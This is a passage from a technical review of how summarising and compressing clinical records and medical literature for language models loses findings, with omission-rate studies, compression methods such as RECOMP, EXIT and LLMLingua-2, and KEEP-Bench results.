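A ratio of 0.5 would be reasonable if the full record contained no such line. Together, the two ratios imply that the line appears in about 51% of records with amyloidosis and 2.6% of those without. But if the summariser keeps such lines only half the time, their absence from a summary is much weaker evidence, with a ratio of about 0.75 and a resulting probability of 1.5%. To interpret a missing line correctly, the answering model needs the rate at which the summariser drops this kind of fact, which it usually doesn't have.

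*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that clinical models confuse absence of evidence with absence of disease. Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, tested for this kind of error with pairs of questions that differed only in whether the evidence was complete. The subjects ranged from student records to lists of contraindications. With a plain prompt, three small models gave a firm "no" in 37%, 41% and 76% of the cases where the correct answer was "unknown". They did especially badly when only the type of source implied that the evidence was partial. Even with better prompts, they recognised the gap in no more than 28% of those cases in the main comparisons. A model answering from a summary that doesn't mention its omissions is in much the same position.

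Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Unknown is not normal*, measured the clinical consequences in 1,200 artificial emergency cases, using standard risk scores for problems such as chest pain and pneumonia. A version of the system that treated every undocumented finding as normal placed 8.5% of patients in too low a risk category. A version that kept "unknown" as a separate value, and asked a simulated clinician about unknowns that could change the category, did so in 0.1% of cases. The study deliberately included many incomplete notes, and in half of the cases the note could not settle the risk category. Real notes may not be much more complete, since in 584 published case reports the documented facts settled the category only 52% of the time.

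### Why a summary can still help

No amount of skill in writing the summary can make up for the missing line. The data-processing inequality, a basic result in information theory, expresses this limit. Let D be the diagnosis, E the source evidence and S a summary computed from that evidence alone. The three form a chain, D → E → S, in which the summary depends on the diagnosis only through the evidence. Then

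I(D; S) ≤ I(D; E),

where I stands for mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In plain words, a summary cannot carry more information about the diagnosis than the evidence from which it came.

The two sides are equal only if the summary is a sufficient statistic, meaning that it gives every diagnosis the same probability as the full evidence would. *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (2026) gives the same condition for compressing the data behind a forecast. A summary that omits the wrist surgery fails this condition because it leaves the probability of amyloidosis at 2% instead of 29%. If the summariser consults another database, the inequality still holds, but E then includes the new material.

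However, the inequality assumes an ideal reader who can extract everything that a text implies. Real models have limited attention and can miss evidence in a long record. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines a measure of information that accounts for these limits, and shows that computation can increase it. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that transforming a text creates no new information but can make existing information easier to use. For example, if a patient's weight appears in 40 separate notes, a summary that reads "gained 6 kg in ten days" could reveal fluid retention to a model that would never have compared the 40 weights, even though it adds nothing for an ideal reader.

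*An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (He, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) found this benefit on LongHealth, a set of artificial records for 20 patients. When a small model first condensed the records for each question, systems scored four percentage points higher than GPT-4o did reading the full text. GPT-4o is an old model, and stronger models may benefit less. In Liao and colleagues' tests, replacing an agent's history with running summaries raised the average score of Qwen3-Next-80B from 0.180 to 0.199, but lowered that of the stronger Grok 4.1 Fast from 0.250 to 0.224.

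He and colleagues also estimate how much information a summary retains about its source text, and report that this estimate tracks performance. It compares how probable the summary is given its own source with how probable it is given the other sources in the set. The estimate reaches its maximum once the summary clearly matches one source, so a summary that identifies the 74-year-old man could get the top score even if it omits his wrist surgery.

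### Better on average, worse for rare diseases

Summarising evidence can raise a system's average accuracy while making it much worse at recognising a rare disease. This is because removing clutter can help with nearly every patient, while losing an unusual finding harms only the few whose diagnosis depends on it. The table gives invented results for 1,000 breathless patients, 2% of whom have amyloidosis.

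| Patients | Number | Correct with full text | Correct with summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common causes | 980 | 784 (80%) | 833 (85%) |
| Amyloidosis | 20 | 12 (60%) | 4 (20%) |
| All | 1,000 | 796 (79.6%) | 837 (83.7%) |

With the summary, the model's overall accuracy is about four points higher, but it misses two-thirds of the amyloidosis cases it caught with the full text. Even if it missed all 12 of those cases, overall accuracy would fall by only 1.2 points, and a slightly larger gain among the other 980 patients would hide the loss. A test on 100 patients from the same clinic would include about two with amyloidosis, too few to reveal the problem.

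Liu, Soni and Nguyen trained prediction models on either real hospital notes or rephrased versions of them. Predictions of death in hospital and readmission within 30 days were about as good with the rephrased notes, since both depend on the patient's overall condition. Models trained on the rephrased notes were 4–10% worse at assigning detailed diagnosis codes, of which there were about 8,000. After five rounds of rephrasing, readmission predictions were still stable, but diagnosis coding had deteriorated further. Testing only the readmission predictions would have missed this loss.

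An average can also hide differences between tasks. The running summaries that Liao and colleagues tested raised the average score of Qwen3-30B, a smaller model, from 0.159 to 0.164 across six tasks. The score for diagnosis rose from 0.096 to 0.175, but scores fell from 0.130 to 0.088 for laboratory tests and from 0.277 to 0.232 for transfers between hospital units.

In the same experiments, however, summaries raised the diagnosis score from 0.086 to 0.181 on a separate set of patients with less common conditions. This model apparently handled the cluttered history so poorly that removing the clutter helped more than any lost findings hurt. Summarising can therefore harm rare diagnoses, but does not always do so. The score of 0.181 is still poor, though, and it is also an average, so it could hide particular diseases that the summaries made harder to recognise.

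## What clinical summaries leave out or change in practice

Published omission rates for clinical summaries range from about 3% to 96%. Most come from hospital studies of summaries that models wrote from patient records for doctors. Some of the spread reflects real differences in quality, but more of it probably comes from what each team counted and how thoroughly it checked.

### What doctors notice while using a summary

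Kahl and colleagues collected physicians' comments on a summary tool from Epic, a large supplier of health record software, before UC San Diego deployed it. Six emergency physicians and four primary care physicians tried the tool on recent patient records in August and September 2024. It ran on the original GPT-4 from March 2023, with the same fixed prompt for every user. Two reviewers sorted the physicians' comments on 147 summaries and counted 46 reports of missing information, 20 of confusing information and 5 of hallucinated or wrong information. They also counted 71 favourable remarks and 27 complaints about technical limits, mainly the token limit.

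The 31% figure (46 of 147) isn't quite an omission rate, because one summary could draw several comments. The physicians also wrote down only what struck them, so omissions that nobody noticed went uncounted. The study has no severity scale. On the vendor's required rating form, 133 of 208 summaries received a favourable rating, but some of these had faults that appeared only in the free comments.

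Kahl and colleagues think the fixed prompt caused some of the omissions, because emergency and primary care physicians need different things from a chart. One summary left out a patient's premenstrual dysphoric disorder, a severe form of premenstrual syndrome, although the disorder had led to changes in her medication. The physician wondered whether the model overlooks symptoms that trouble women, and the reviewers categorised the comment under bias. One case can't show whether the model has that tendency. A model answering from that summary alone would have lacked the reason for the medication changes.

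Williams and colleagues had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo summarise 100 random adult visits to the emergency department at UC San Francisco between 2012 and 2023. They then checked every section of the summaries for inaccurate statements, hallucinations and omissions of relevant clinical information. Of GPT-4's summaries, 47% omitted something relevant, 42% contained a hallucination, 10% contained an inaccuracy and 33% had none of these errors. Only 10% of GPT-3.5-turbo's summaries were free of errors.

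Both models are obsolete, and current ones very likely make fewer of these errors, but where they occurred is still of interest. Omissions clustered in the physical examination and the history of the presenting complaint, the parts of an emergency note that a diagnosis mostly depends on. Hallucinations and inaccuracies clustered in the plan.

The errors had an average harm score of 0.57 on a scale with a maximum of 7. Three errors scored 4 (potential permanent harm) or higher. The average would be low if most omissions were trivial, even if a rare omission changed a diagnosis.

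### Looking harder for omissions

Two studies at Stanford used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write the hospital course, the part of a discharge summary that describes what happened during the stay. One was the pilot in which physicians reported omissions in 25% of the summaries they gave feedback on. In that pilot, 11 hospital physicians used a multi-step tool built on the model for ten weeks, according to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*.

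In the other study, Lin and colleagues had the model write 25 hospital courses and checked them for omissions. Their software ranked the sentences in each patient's notes by how likely a clinician would be to include them, then picked the ten highest-ranked sentences that the summary did not cover. Two board-certified clinicians judged whether each was a clinically meaningful omission. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.64 omissions per summary, and both confirmed an average of 2.84. Of the 25 summaries, 24 (96%) had at least one omission that both clinicians confirmed.

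The gap between 25% and 96% is more likely due to how each study looked for omissions, though the pilot's tool may have written more complete summaries. Physicians in the pilot reported what they noticed while working, whereas Lin's clinicians judged a list of likely omissions with the full notes beside it.

A second result from Lin and colleagues supports this reading. They ran an alternative search on the same 25 summaries, in which a language model scored the importance of every sentence in the notes. Of its ten best candidates per summary, at least one clinician confirmed an average of 3.32 as omissions, and both confirmed 0.68. Both clinicians confirmed the same omission in only 12 summaries (48%), compared with 96% of summaries under the other search.

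Even the higher count could be too low, since the clinicians saw only ten candidates from each search and nobody read the full notes looking for more. It could also be too high. Lin and colleagues included no decoys, such as trivial sentences or ones that the summary already covered, so they couldn't measure how readily the clinicians accepted candidates. Each candidate also came with a short model-written explanation of its context, which may have made the candidate seem more important.

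### Notes that the tool never used

A summary can also lack a finding because the tool never used the note that contained it. In an August 2026 preprint, Bodanki, Capone and colleagues evaluated an Epic tool called IP Insights across seven hospitals. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), the tool produced 706 summaries for 445 patient encounters and used an average of 5.8% of the available notes, which would be about 23 notes for a patient with 400.

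The share of information lost is probably smaller than the share of notes lost, because staff copy so much text forward and a good selection would favour the most useful notes. Kahl and colleagues tested a version that drew on hospital discharge summaries and the notes of emergency and clinic physicians, a sensible choice for most patients. But a single line from 2019 about wrist surgery would probably be in one of the other 377 notes, and an evaluation that compares the summary only with the selected notes would not count that line as an omission.

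Bodanki and colleagues also compared 385 pairs of original and regenerated summaries from the tool. Only 32.7% had identical wording, and 37.9% had the same meaning. Many of the differences may be trivial, but if a finding can appear in one version and not in the next, a test that generates each summary once will miss some omissions that patients would later encounter.

### Findings that changed

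Kahl and colleagues give two accounts of the aortic stenosis error. In the more direct one, the physician's own comment, the stenosis was "severe" in the cardiology note but "moderate" in the summary, so the summary probably understated the disease. Severe stenosis often requires a new valve, while moderate stenosis is usually monitored, so a model given this summary would be more likely to recommend waiting.

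Wrong information was reported only five times in 147 summaries, but Bodanki and colleagues got a very different result with an automated detector. They broke 671 summaries into 40,452 small factual units, and the detector flagged 11.79% of the units as hallucinated. That is roughly seven of the about 60 units in an average summary. The headline's "twelve percent of time" is misleading because the figure is a share of units.

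The detector agreed with physicians on 96.95% of units, but that check covered only 295 units from five summaries. If all the disagreements were false alarms, and false alarms were as frequent elsewhere, the true rate would be closer to 9%. Many of the flagged units may also be harmless.

Omissions seem to be more frequent than hallucinations, but the gap is much wider when reviewers report what they notice than when they check every section. Omissions outnumbered hallucinations by nine to one in Kahl and colleagues' study, but by only 47% to 42% in Williams and colleagues' study.

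### What happens to an unconfirmed diagnosis

A summary can present a doubtful diagnosis as confirmed, keep it as a possibility, or leave it out. Liu and colleagues measured this by adding diagnoses to the records of 300 intensive care patients and having six models summarise them. They counted an added diagnosis as passed on only if it did not appear in the same model's summary of the original record.

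The share of possible diagnoses passed on to the summary ranged from 2.5% to 31.2%, depending on the model and on whether the diagnosis commonly accompanies the patient's main illness. Nearly all of those passed on were still "possible" in the summary, and no model made more than 0.6% of them more certain. This is much better than Belem and colleagues found when models paraphrased radiology sentences. The prompt may explain part of the difference, because it told the models to hedge each finding exactly as the notes did. Liu and colleagues also used only three labels, so a shift from "cannot be excluded" to "probable" would have counted as no change.

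In most of the other cases, the summary dropped the diagnosis. That was usually right here, since the diagnosis was an artificial addition with little to support it. The experiment doesn't show how often the same models would drop a well-founded suspicion, which could be a serious omission.

An LLM judge gave the highest accuracy ratings to summaries from the two models that passed on the most unconfirmed diagnoses, and the lowest to summaries from the model that passed on the fewest. A model that follows its source closely will reproduce the source's mistakes along with its facts. Longer additions also seemed more likely to reach the summaries. Additions of up to six words appeared in 6.6% of summaries, compared with about 14% for additions of seven to twelve words, though these groups were small.

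### What model-written notes do to the next model

Liu and colleagues also tested what happens as model-written summaries accumulate in a health record. They inserted summaries of earlier notes so that the summaries made up between 5% and 50% of the record, then had seven models write the hospital course from that record. For comparison, they inserted equal amounts of either text copied from earlier human-written notes or template text with no facts about the patient.

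The copied and template text made little difference. When the record included model-written summaries, all seven models produced hospital courses that matched the clinician's version less closely. When half of the record was model-written, an LLM judge rated the main model's accuracy 0.47 points lower on a five-point scale than it did with copied snippets. The effect was consistent but modest, about half the ordinary variation between two runs on the same record.

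The content of the inserted summaries seems to be the cause, since having a model reword the copied notes without changing their content had almost no effect. With the summaries inserted, the hospital courses were longer and made more claims that were missing from the clinician's version, though hardly more that contradicted it. Some of the extra claims were probably true details that the clinician had chosen to leave out, so part of the decline may be a loss of focus rather than of accuracy.

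The original notes all stayed in the record in this experiment, so the models could still read whatever the inserted summaries had left out. In a summarisation step, the summary usually replaces the notes, so the losses could be larger.

### Summaries of medical literature

There is much less evidence on summaries of papers. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization*, Lozano, Ihara and colleagues (2026) tested the system that most closely matches a summarisation step. It searches PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, and discards irrelevant abstracts. It then condenses each remaining abstract to focus on the question and combines the condensed versions into an answer.

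Ten headache specialists each wrote a 200- to 300-word answer to a different clinical question. The system answered the same ten questions with each of three models in early 2025. Each specialist then graded all four answers to five questions that colleagues had answered, without knowing who or what had written them. Each answer started with 10 points and lost one for each flaw, so subtracting the average score from 10 gives the average number of flaws per answer. Completeness flaws were missing concepts, incomplete statements and missing key references. Correctness flaws were fabricated content, misread papers and fabricated citations.

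| Author | Completeness flaws | Correctness flaws | Usefulness (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 1.14 | 0.86 | 8.14 |
| Sonnet (Anthropic) | 1.60 | 0.88 | 7.34 |
| GPT-4o | 1.74 | 1.84 | 6.60 |
| Llama 3.1 | 2.14 | 1.44 | 6.12 |

GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 gave significantly less complete answers than the specialists. Sonnet's answers did not differ significantly from the specialists' on any measure, although ten questions are too few to rule out a moderate difference. The specialists' answers lost more points for fabricated content than Sonnet's did, which suggests that graders also used that category for ordinary mistakes.

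Lozano and colleagues did not trace each missing concept to its source, so some losses may come from the search or the relevance filter rather than from summarisation. The system also used only abstracts, which often omit uncommon adverse effects and results for small subgroups, so these may have been missing before the first summary. The grading scheme has no separate category for either.

The details the specialists missed most, according to their written comments, were doses, contraindications and unsettled questions. One specialist found a GPT-4o answer more useful than the specialist-written one because it gave dose ranges. They also warned against repeating doses that researchers had tested in a trial but regulators had not approved for clinical use. A summary that repeats such a dose without this context loses a qualifier, much like the summaries of medical abstracts in which Peters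 and Chin-Yee counted overly broad conclusions. Lozano and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison with systematic reviews, in which models were often overconfident and not sceptical enough.

### Omissions by human authors

Clinicians leave out most of the record as well. Lin and colleagues had a model compare the notes in their dataset, sentence by sentence, with the hospital courses written by clinicians. The clinicians directly stated the content of 5.9% of the note sentences and indirectly reflected another 30.5%. The remaining 63.5% had no counterpart in the hospital courses. These shares are approximate because the model's labels agreed only moderately with clinicians' labels.

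A summary is meant to leave things out, and a fair comparison would measure how often people leave out something important. Lin and colleagues did not search the clinicians' own hospital courses for omissions, so the average of 5.64 omissions they report has no human baseline. Doctors might not do much better under the same search.

*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) is the largest direct comparison. For 292 patients discharged from a Dutch academic hospital in one week of April 2025, the researchers paired the physician's summary with one written by GPT-4o in an Epic tool. Eight clinicians, two to each pair, scored the summaries from 1 to 5 without knowing which was which. Median completeness was 5.0 for the physicians and 4.5 for the model. The model's summaries were about as correct as the physicians'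 and more concise. They averaged 124 words against the physicians' 204, which may explain some of the difference in completeness.

Twenty of the model's summaries (6.8%) scored 2 or lower for completeness. Ten of these lacked parts of the clinical course, nine lacked the management plan, seven lacked additional diagnostic tests and five lacked the diagnosis or working diagnosis. Mehri and colleagues categorised these omissions only for the model's summaries, so their results don't show how often physicians leave out the same information.

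The clinicians who scored the summaries could not see the full patient record. They could tell when a summary lacked a diagnosis, but not when both versions omitted an allergy. They identified no hallucinations, but this means little because they could not check plausible inventions against the record. Both the physicians and the model probably left out more than these scores show.

*Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* reports a blinded, retrospective comparison in which a model's one-line patient summaries scored higher than physicians' for accuracy, completeness and clinical usefulness. The system guided the model with selected examples. A single line holds very few facts, so completeness here mostly means choosing the right ones, which is a narrower task than describing a hospital stay.

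People and models may also overlook different things, so a doctor who edits a model's draft could produce a more complete summary than either would alone. Stanford University quotes one user of the pilot's tool who saved little time but valued that it "highlighted these things that I wasn't fully aware of". When a draft goes directly to an answering model, no doctor fills in what the draft left out.

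### Why the rates differ so much

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) report the lowest figures, in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They found an omission rate of 3.45% and a hallucination rate of 1.47% across 450 clinical notes, as quoted by Kahl and colleagues. All seven authors list an affiliation with Tortus AI, a London company, and the study tests their own system for generating documents. They therefore have an interest in low error rates, though the figures may still be accurate.

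The unit explains more than the affiliation does. Since 3.45% of 450 is 15.5, the figure can't be a share of notes, and must count something smaller, presumably sentences or facts. Suppose that a summary should contain 18 facts and that the model omits each one with a probability of 3.45%, independently of the others. The share of summaries with at least one omission is then

1 − 0.9655¹⁸ ≈ 0.47,

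the same 47% that Williams and colleagues found for GPT-4. With 60 facts, it would be 88%. A rate of 3.45% and a rate of 47% could therefore describe equally complete summaries.

Among studies that do count whole summaries, the results rise with the effort that went into finding omissions:

| Study | Model | How omissions came to light | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mehri and colleagues | GPT-4o | Clinicians scored completeness without seeing the record | 6.8% of summaries scored 2 or lower out of 5 |
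| Stanford pilot | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Physicians gave feedback during routine work | 25% had an omission |
| Williams and colleagues | GPT-4 | Reviewers checked every section for three kinds of error | 47% had an omission |
| Lin and colleagues, language model search | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Two clinicians judged ten candidates per summary | 48% had an omission that both confirmed |
| Lin and colleagues, trained search | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Two clinicians judged ten candidates per summary | 96% had an omission that both confirmed |

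The rates don't follow the age of the models. GPT-4, the oldest of the three, has the middle rate, and a newer model has the highest. The tasks and thresholds also differ, so the table can't be used to rank the models. Studies that use an LLM judge to do the counting may report rates near the low end, because such judges tend to overlook missing content. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) examines this weakness.

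Clinicians also disagree about which missing facts matter. In Lin and colleagues' trained search, at least one of the two clinicians confirmed 141 of the 250 candidate omissions, but both confirmed only 71. Requiring both clinicians to agree would therefore have given about half as many omissions from the same summaries as accepting either clinician's judgement.

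## Choosing a compression method and a model to run it

The hospital tools described so far use a general language model to write a new, shorter text, which researchers call abstractive compression. Extractive compression keeps some of the original wording instead, either whole sentences or individual words. A system can also copy facts into a fixed form. Each approach tends to lose different things, as this short invented note shows:

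> No history of bleeding. Takes apixaban 5 mg twice daily for atrial fibrillation. Continue this after discharge. If platelets fall below 50, stop it and call haematology. Daughter will collect her at noon.

Apixaban prevents blood clots, but both apixaban and a low platelet count make bleeding more likely. In this example, the question is which drug the patient should take after discharge. The outputs below are also invented, and show plausible failures rather than typical results.

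| Method | Possible output | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence selection | Takes apixaban 5 mg twice daily for atrial fibrillation. Continue this after discharge. | The negation and the exception are gone. |
| Token deletion | history bleeding. apixaban 5 mg twice daily atrial fibrillation. Continue discharge. platelets below 50, stop call haematology. | The patient now seems to have bled before and to have a low platelet count. |
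| Written summary | She takes apixaban for atrial fibrillation and should continue it after discharge, with platelet monitoring. | The dose and the bleeding history are gone, and an instruction to stop has become "monitoring". |
| Fixed fields | Drug: apixaban. Dose: 5 mg twice daily. Reason: atrial fibrillation. Bleeding history: none. Plan: continue. | The form has no field for the exception. |

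The second output makes two false statements about the patient, even though every word in it comes from the note. Using only the original words therefore does not always preserve their meaning.

### Sentence selection

Xu, Shi and Choi (2023), in *RECOMP*, trained a small model to convert the question and each retrieved sentence into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. It scores a sentence *s* by multiplying the two vectors together,

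score(*s*) = v(question) · v(*s*),

and keeps the one or two sentences with the highest scores. To train it, they gave the answering model one candidate sentence at a time and noted which made the correct answer most probable. RECOMP therefore learns to find the single most useful sentence, and it reads each sentence in isolation. The instruction to "stop it" if platelets fall doesn't name the drug, so this method could easily rank it low.

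Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *EXIT*, addressed this weakness by having a model read the whole document along with each sentence. The model has two billion parameters, the numbers that it learns in training and a rough measure of its size. It estimates how probable "Yes" and "No" are as answers to whether the sentence is relevant, and the score is

P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)).

EXIT keeps every sentence that scores above a threshold, in the original order, so the amount it keeps varies with the question. On four sets of general-knowledge questions, a model answered 37.9% exactly right with EXIT and 34.4% with the full documents. The average time per question was 0.8 seconds with EXIT, 1.0 seconds with the full documents and 8.4 seconds with a compressor that writes its own text.

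In *Provence*, Chirkova, Formal and colleagues (2025) asked a language model to answer questions from numbered sentences and cite the ones it used, then trained a much smaller model on those citations. Provence processes the question and a passage together, estimates whether each token should be kept, and keeps a whole sentence if more than half its tokens pass a threshold. It removed 50% to 80% of the text with little or no loss of accuracy, including on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with answers in PubMed. It can also remove text while ranking the search results, so the removal adds almost no computation.

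Provence usually found a test sentence hidden in a passage, but did worse when that sentence was at the very beginning or end. Chirkova and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of such examples in training. Radiology reports usually end with the radiologist's conclusion, so anyone planning to use Provence on them should first check that it keeps the conclusion.

*AttnComp* (Luo, Cao and Luo, 2025) judges relevance by a language model's attention weights, which indicate how much the model draws on each part of its input. It keeps the smallest set of documents whose weights add up to more than a threshold.

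*Less is More* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a sentence selector designed for phones and other small devices. It identifies the type of answer a question calls for, such as a date or a person, and looks for sentences that contain that type or resemble the question. Its two models take up only about 40 MB, which might appeal to a clinic that wants to keep records on its own hardware. But "denies chest pain" contains no date, person or place, so the selector could keep it only if it resembled the question.

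### Token deletion

Pan, Wu and colleagues (2024) developed *LLMLingua-2*, which compresses text by deciding separately whether to keep each word. They told GPT-4 to shorten meeting transcripts only by removing words, then trained a small model to predict which words GPT-4 would keep. To cut a text of N words to a fraction τ of its length, LLMLingua-2 keeps the τN words with the highest predicted probability of being kept, in their original order. GPT-3.5 scored 86.9% on questions about the meetings when given transcripts cut to about a third of their length, compared with 87.8% when given the full transcripts.

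LLMLingua-2 compresses text without using the question, so a system can compress a guideline once and reuse the result, but the compressor can't favour the facts that a particular patient's case needs. It was also trained on imperfect examples. Pan and colleagues show one GPT-4 compression of a passage in which a city manager recommends three resolutions, but the compressed text lists only two.

*When Compression Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) examined which words LLMLingua-2 removes from models' step-by-step reasoning. LLMLingua-2 mostly deleted stop words (common words such as "the" and "of") and tended to keep mathematical symbols. In a clinical note, it might therefore be more likely to keep the figures in a dose than the small words around them. This is worrying because standard stop-word lists often include "no", "not" and "if".

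A system can protect some text from deletion. In a test on programming problems, *Cross-Lingual Token Arbitrage* (2026) removed the lines needed for grading before running LLMLingua-2 and put them back unchanged afterwards. It also set the compressor to keep a list of tokens, in this case punctuation. A clinical system could protect an allergy list and words such as "no" and "unless" in the same way. The word list would be hard to complete, though, because clinicians also write "denies", "absent" and "ruled out".

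### Written summaries

RECOMP's second compressor writes a summary. To train it, the researchers had GPT-3.5 summarise the retrieved documents for each training question and kept the summaries that improved the answering model's performance. They then trained a 775-million-parameter model to write similar summaries. This model can return nothing if the documents seem unhelpful, which removes clutter, but if it misjudged a useful document, the answering model would receive none of its contents.

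Xu, Shi and Choi checked 30 of these summaries by hand for each of three question sets. The source documents fully supported 80% and 83% of them in the two simpler sets, but only 67% in the set whose questions require combining several documents, as diagnosis often does.

In *BRIEF-Pro*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a three-billion-parameter model to summarise more than 10,000 words in a requested number of sentences. To make the training summaries, they took passages known to contain the answer and trimmed sentences from both ends. They removed a sentence if the correct answer became more probable without it, and stopped when they reached a sentence that helped. This teaches the model to keep whatever leads to one expected answer, but for a diagnosis, the answering model also needs evidence against the leading candidate.

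A general model can summarise evidence from a prompt, without special training. In *Multilingual Medical Reasoning for Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2025), Qwen3-32B rewrites the five best-matching passages for each medical exam question to make them concise and avoid duplication. *SCOPE* (2025) adds a safeguard. A separate tool picks out names and other key terms, and the summariser is prompted to focus on them. If the rewritten text is much too short, the software uses the key terms instead.

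### Fixed fields

With fixed fields, a designer lists the facts the answering model should receive, such as each drug, its dose and any allergies. A model or a rule then fills in the fields from the source. If the form distinguishes "none" from "not recorded", an empty field reveals a gap that a fluent paragraph would hide.

However, a form captures only the kinds of information its designer expected. In the example, a free-text field for exceptions would have kept the instruction about platelets, but a form with many such fields becomes a written summary. Original excerpts also performed better than extracted facts in the tests by Akinrele and colleagues.

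Each field should also link to the sentence that supports it. *Toward Complete Hospital Discharge Summarization with Abstract Meaning Representation* (2026) uses such links for whole sentences. It builds discharge summaries from the original wording of the source notes and links each part to its note so that a reviewer can check it.

### Tests on patient records

Few studies compare these methods on medical text, and those that do mostly use small models to answer the questions. *Inhibitory Attention for Clinical Long-Context Reasoning* shortened full health records and asked Qwen2.5-7B questions about them. The model answered 13.3% of questions correctly when LLMLingua-2 had cut each record to about 2,000 words, 14.5% when it read the record in parts and combined the results, and 25.3% when it was given sentences selected for the question. The result favours compressors that use the question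 to choose what to keep, but the last method is the paper's own, and the percentages are consistent with a sample of only 83 questions, with 21 correct answers against 11 and 12.

Zhu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Token to Token Pair*, tested compression on hospital records written as lists of events. They asked a 1.5-billion-parameter model which of 25 conditions each intensive care patient had. The model reached an F1 score of 0.201 with the full list and 0.073 with a summary about 1% as long. When LLMLingua-2 removed only 30% of the tokens, the score was 0.020. Part of this drop came from garbled replies. Only 40% were in the required format, compared with 97% for the full list.

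Token deletion did not cause this damage in ordinary discharge summaries, where the same model's score for predicting readmission rose from 0.298 to 0.313. A list of test results has few unnecessary words, so almost anything a compressor deletes from it is data. The models were tiny by current standards and all the scores were low, so these results suggest caution in compressing lists and tables but don't show how much harm it would do to a modern system.

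Zhu and colleagues also offer a lossless alternative, MedTPE, which replaces pairs of tokens that often occur together in medical records with single new tokens. This shortens the input by up to 31%, and they suggest that about 30% is the practical limit for lossless compression of such records. MedTPE requires changing the answering model's vocabulary, which customers can't do with a closed commercial model.

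Removing repeated text first can save more. *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (2026) cites an earlier study which found that 54% of the text in progress notes duplicated earlier notes from the same admission. The paper's tool, TRACE, uses the record system's own data to find and remove text that staff copied or inserted from a template. Models extracted facts and predicted outcomes as well without this text as with it.

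*DistillNote* (2025) evaluates over 192,000 written summaries at three levels of compression. It tests how well models can make clinical predictions from them, which doesn't show whether the summaries kept each necessary fact.

### KEEP-Bench

KEEP-Bench, which Man and colleagues released in October 2026, does check each fact, although its texts are not clinical. It has 4,102 cases averaging about 3,100 tokens, in three settings:

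- **Parallel evidence (900 cases).** The question has two valid readings, and the compressed text must support both. One question asks about the prime minister of Virelia, but the documents describe both a Republic of Virelia and a Federal State of Virelia.
- **Conditional evidence (1,364 cases).** One of the necessary facts holds only under a stated condition. For example, a region has 45,000 species of wildlife according to one survey from the last century, while other surveys give different numbers.
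- **Imbalanced evidence (1,838 cases).** Several answers matter equally, but the documents discuss some at length and mention others in one sentence. A question about returning online purchases comes with long passages on European and Chinese rules and a single sentence on Australia's. These cases cover either science or policy.

GPT-5.2 judges whether each necessary fact survives. If zᵢ is 1 when fact i survives and 0 when it does not, the score for a case with n facts is

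z₁ × z₂ × … × zₙ,

so one missing fact reduces the score to zero. The judge agreed with human reviewers on 93% of 300 decisions.

The table gives the percentage of cases in which everything survived. The last column shows the average computation per case, in trillions of operations. The number before "B" in a model's name is roughly its size in billions of parameters.

| Compressor | All | Parallel | Conditional | Science | Policy | Computation |
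|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECOMP, written | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 6 |
| RECOMP, selected sentences | 4.8 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 11.4 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| EXIT | 6.3 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 10.5 | 7.6 | 60 |
| BRIEF-Pro | 6.7 | 0.0 | 19.9 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 22 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 5.5 | 2.3 | 8.3 | 5.9 | 4.1 | 19 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25.0 | 24.6 | 27.9 | 22.1 | 24.4 | 34 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 53.8 | 43.9 | 54.5 | 63.2 | 52.1 | 91 |
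| Gemma-4-31B | 66.8 | 57.6 | 71.2 | 69.9 | 65.8 | 240 |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.9 | 42.1 | 44.6 | 31.3 | 40.5 | 339 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 38.7 | 31.9 | 37.0 | 60.3 | 22.6 | not public |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 61.6 | 63.8 | 70.0 | 45.5 | 65.0 | not public |

All the dedicated compressors scored below 10%, although they had done well in their developers' tests. Those tests mostly counted correct short answers, which can miss silent evidence loss. Man and colleagues also had the selectors keep a fixed number of sentences, whereas EXIT normally keeps every sentence that scores above its threshold. EXIT might score higher that way, but its output would be longer.

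The scoring is strict because a case passes only if the compressed text keeps every fact. A compressor that keeps 90% of facts would pass only about 66% of four-fact cases if its losses were independent, which is about the same as Gemma-4-31B's pass rate. But missing facts did affect answers. On 200 questions with two valid answers, GPT-5.2 found both in 94% of cases with the full text, 96% with compressed text that had kept every fact, and only 11.5% with compressed text that had lost at least one.

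**Model rankings change with the task.** Claude Haiku 4.5 scored twice as high as GPT-5.4-mini on parallel evidence but 15 points lower on science. Llama-3.1-8B, an older small model, kept everything in 4.1% of science cases but 34.5% of policy cases, where it beat GPT-5.4-mini. A model that summarises clinical trials well may therefore summarise patient records poorly, so a hospital needs to test it on both.

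**Larger models keep more, but the model family also matters.** Gemma-4-31B scored 27 points higher than Qwen3-32B with 29% less computation. The larger Gemma models also tended to lose fewer facts when they failed. In 991 cases where all four Gemma models lost at least one fact, the smallest model lost exactly one 15.8% of the time, and the largest 61.0%. A summary missing one fact is better than one missing four, but a reviewer may find the gap harder to notice.

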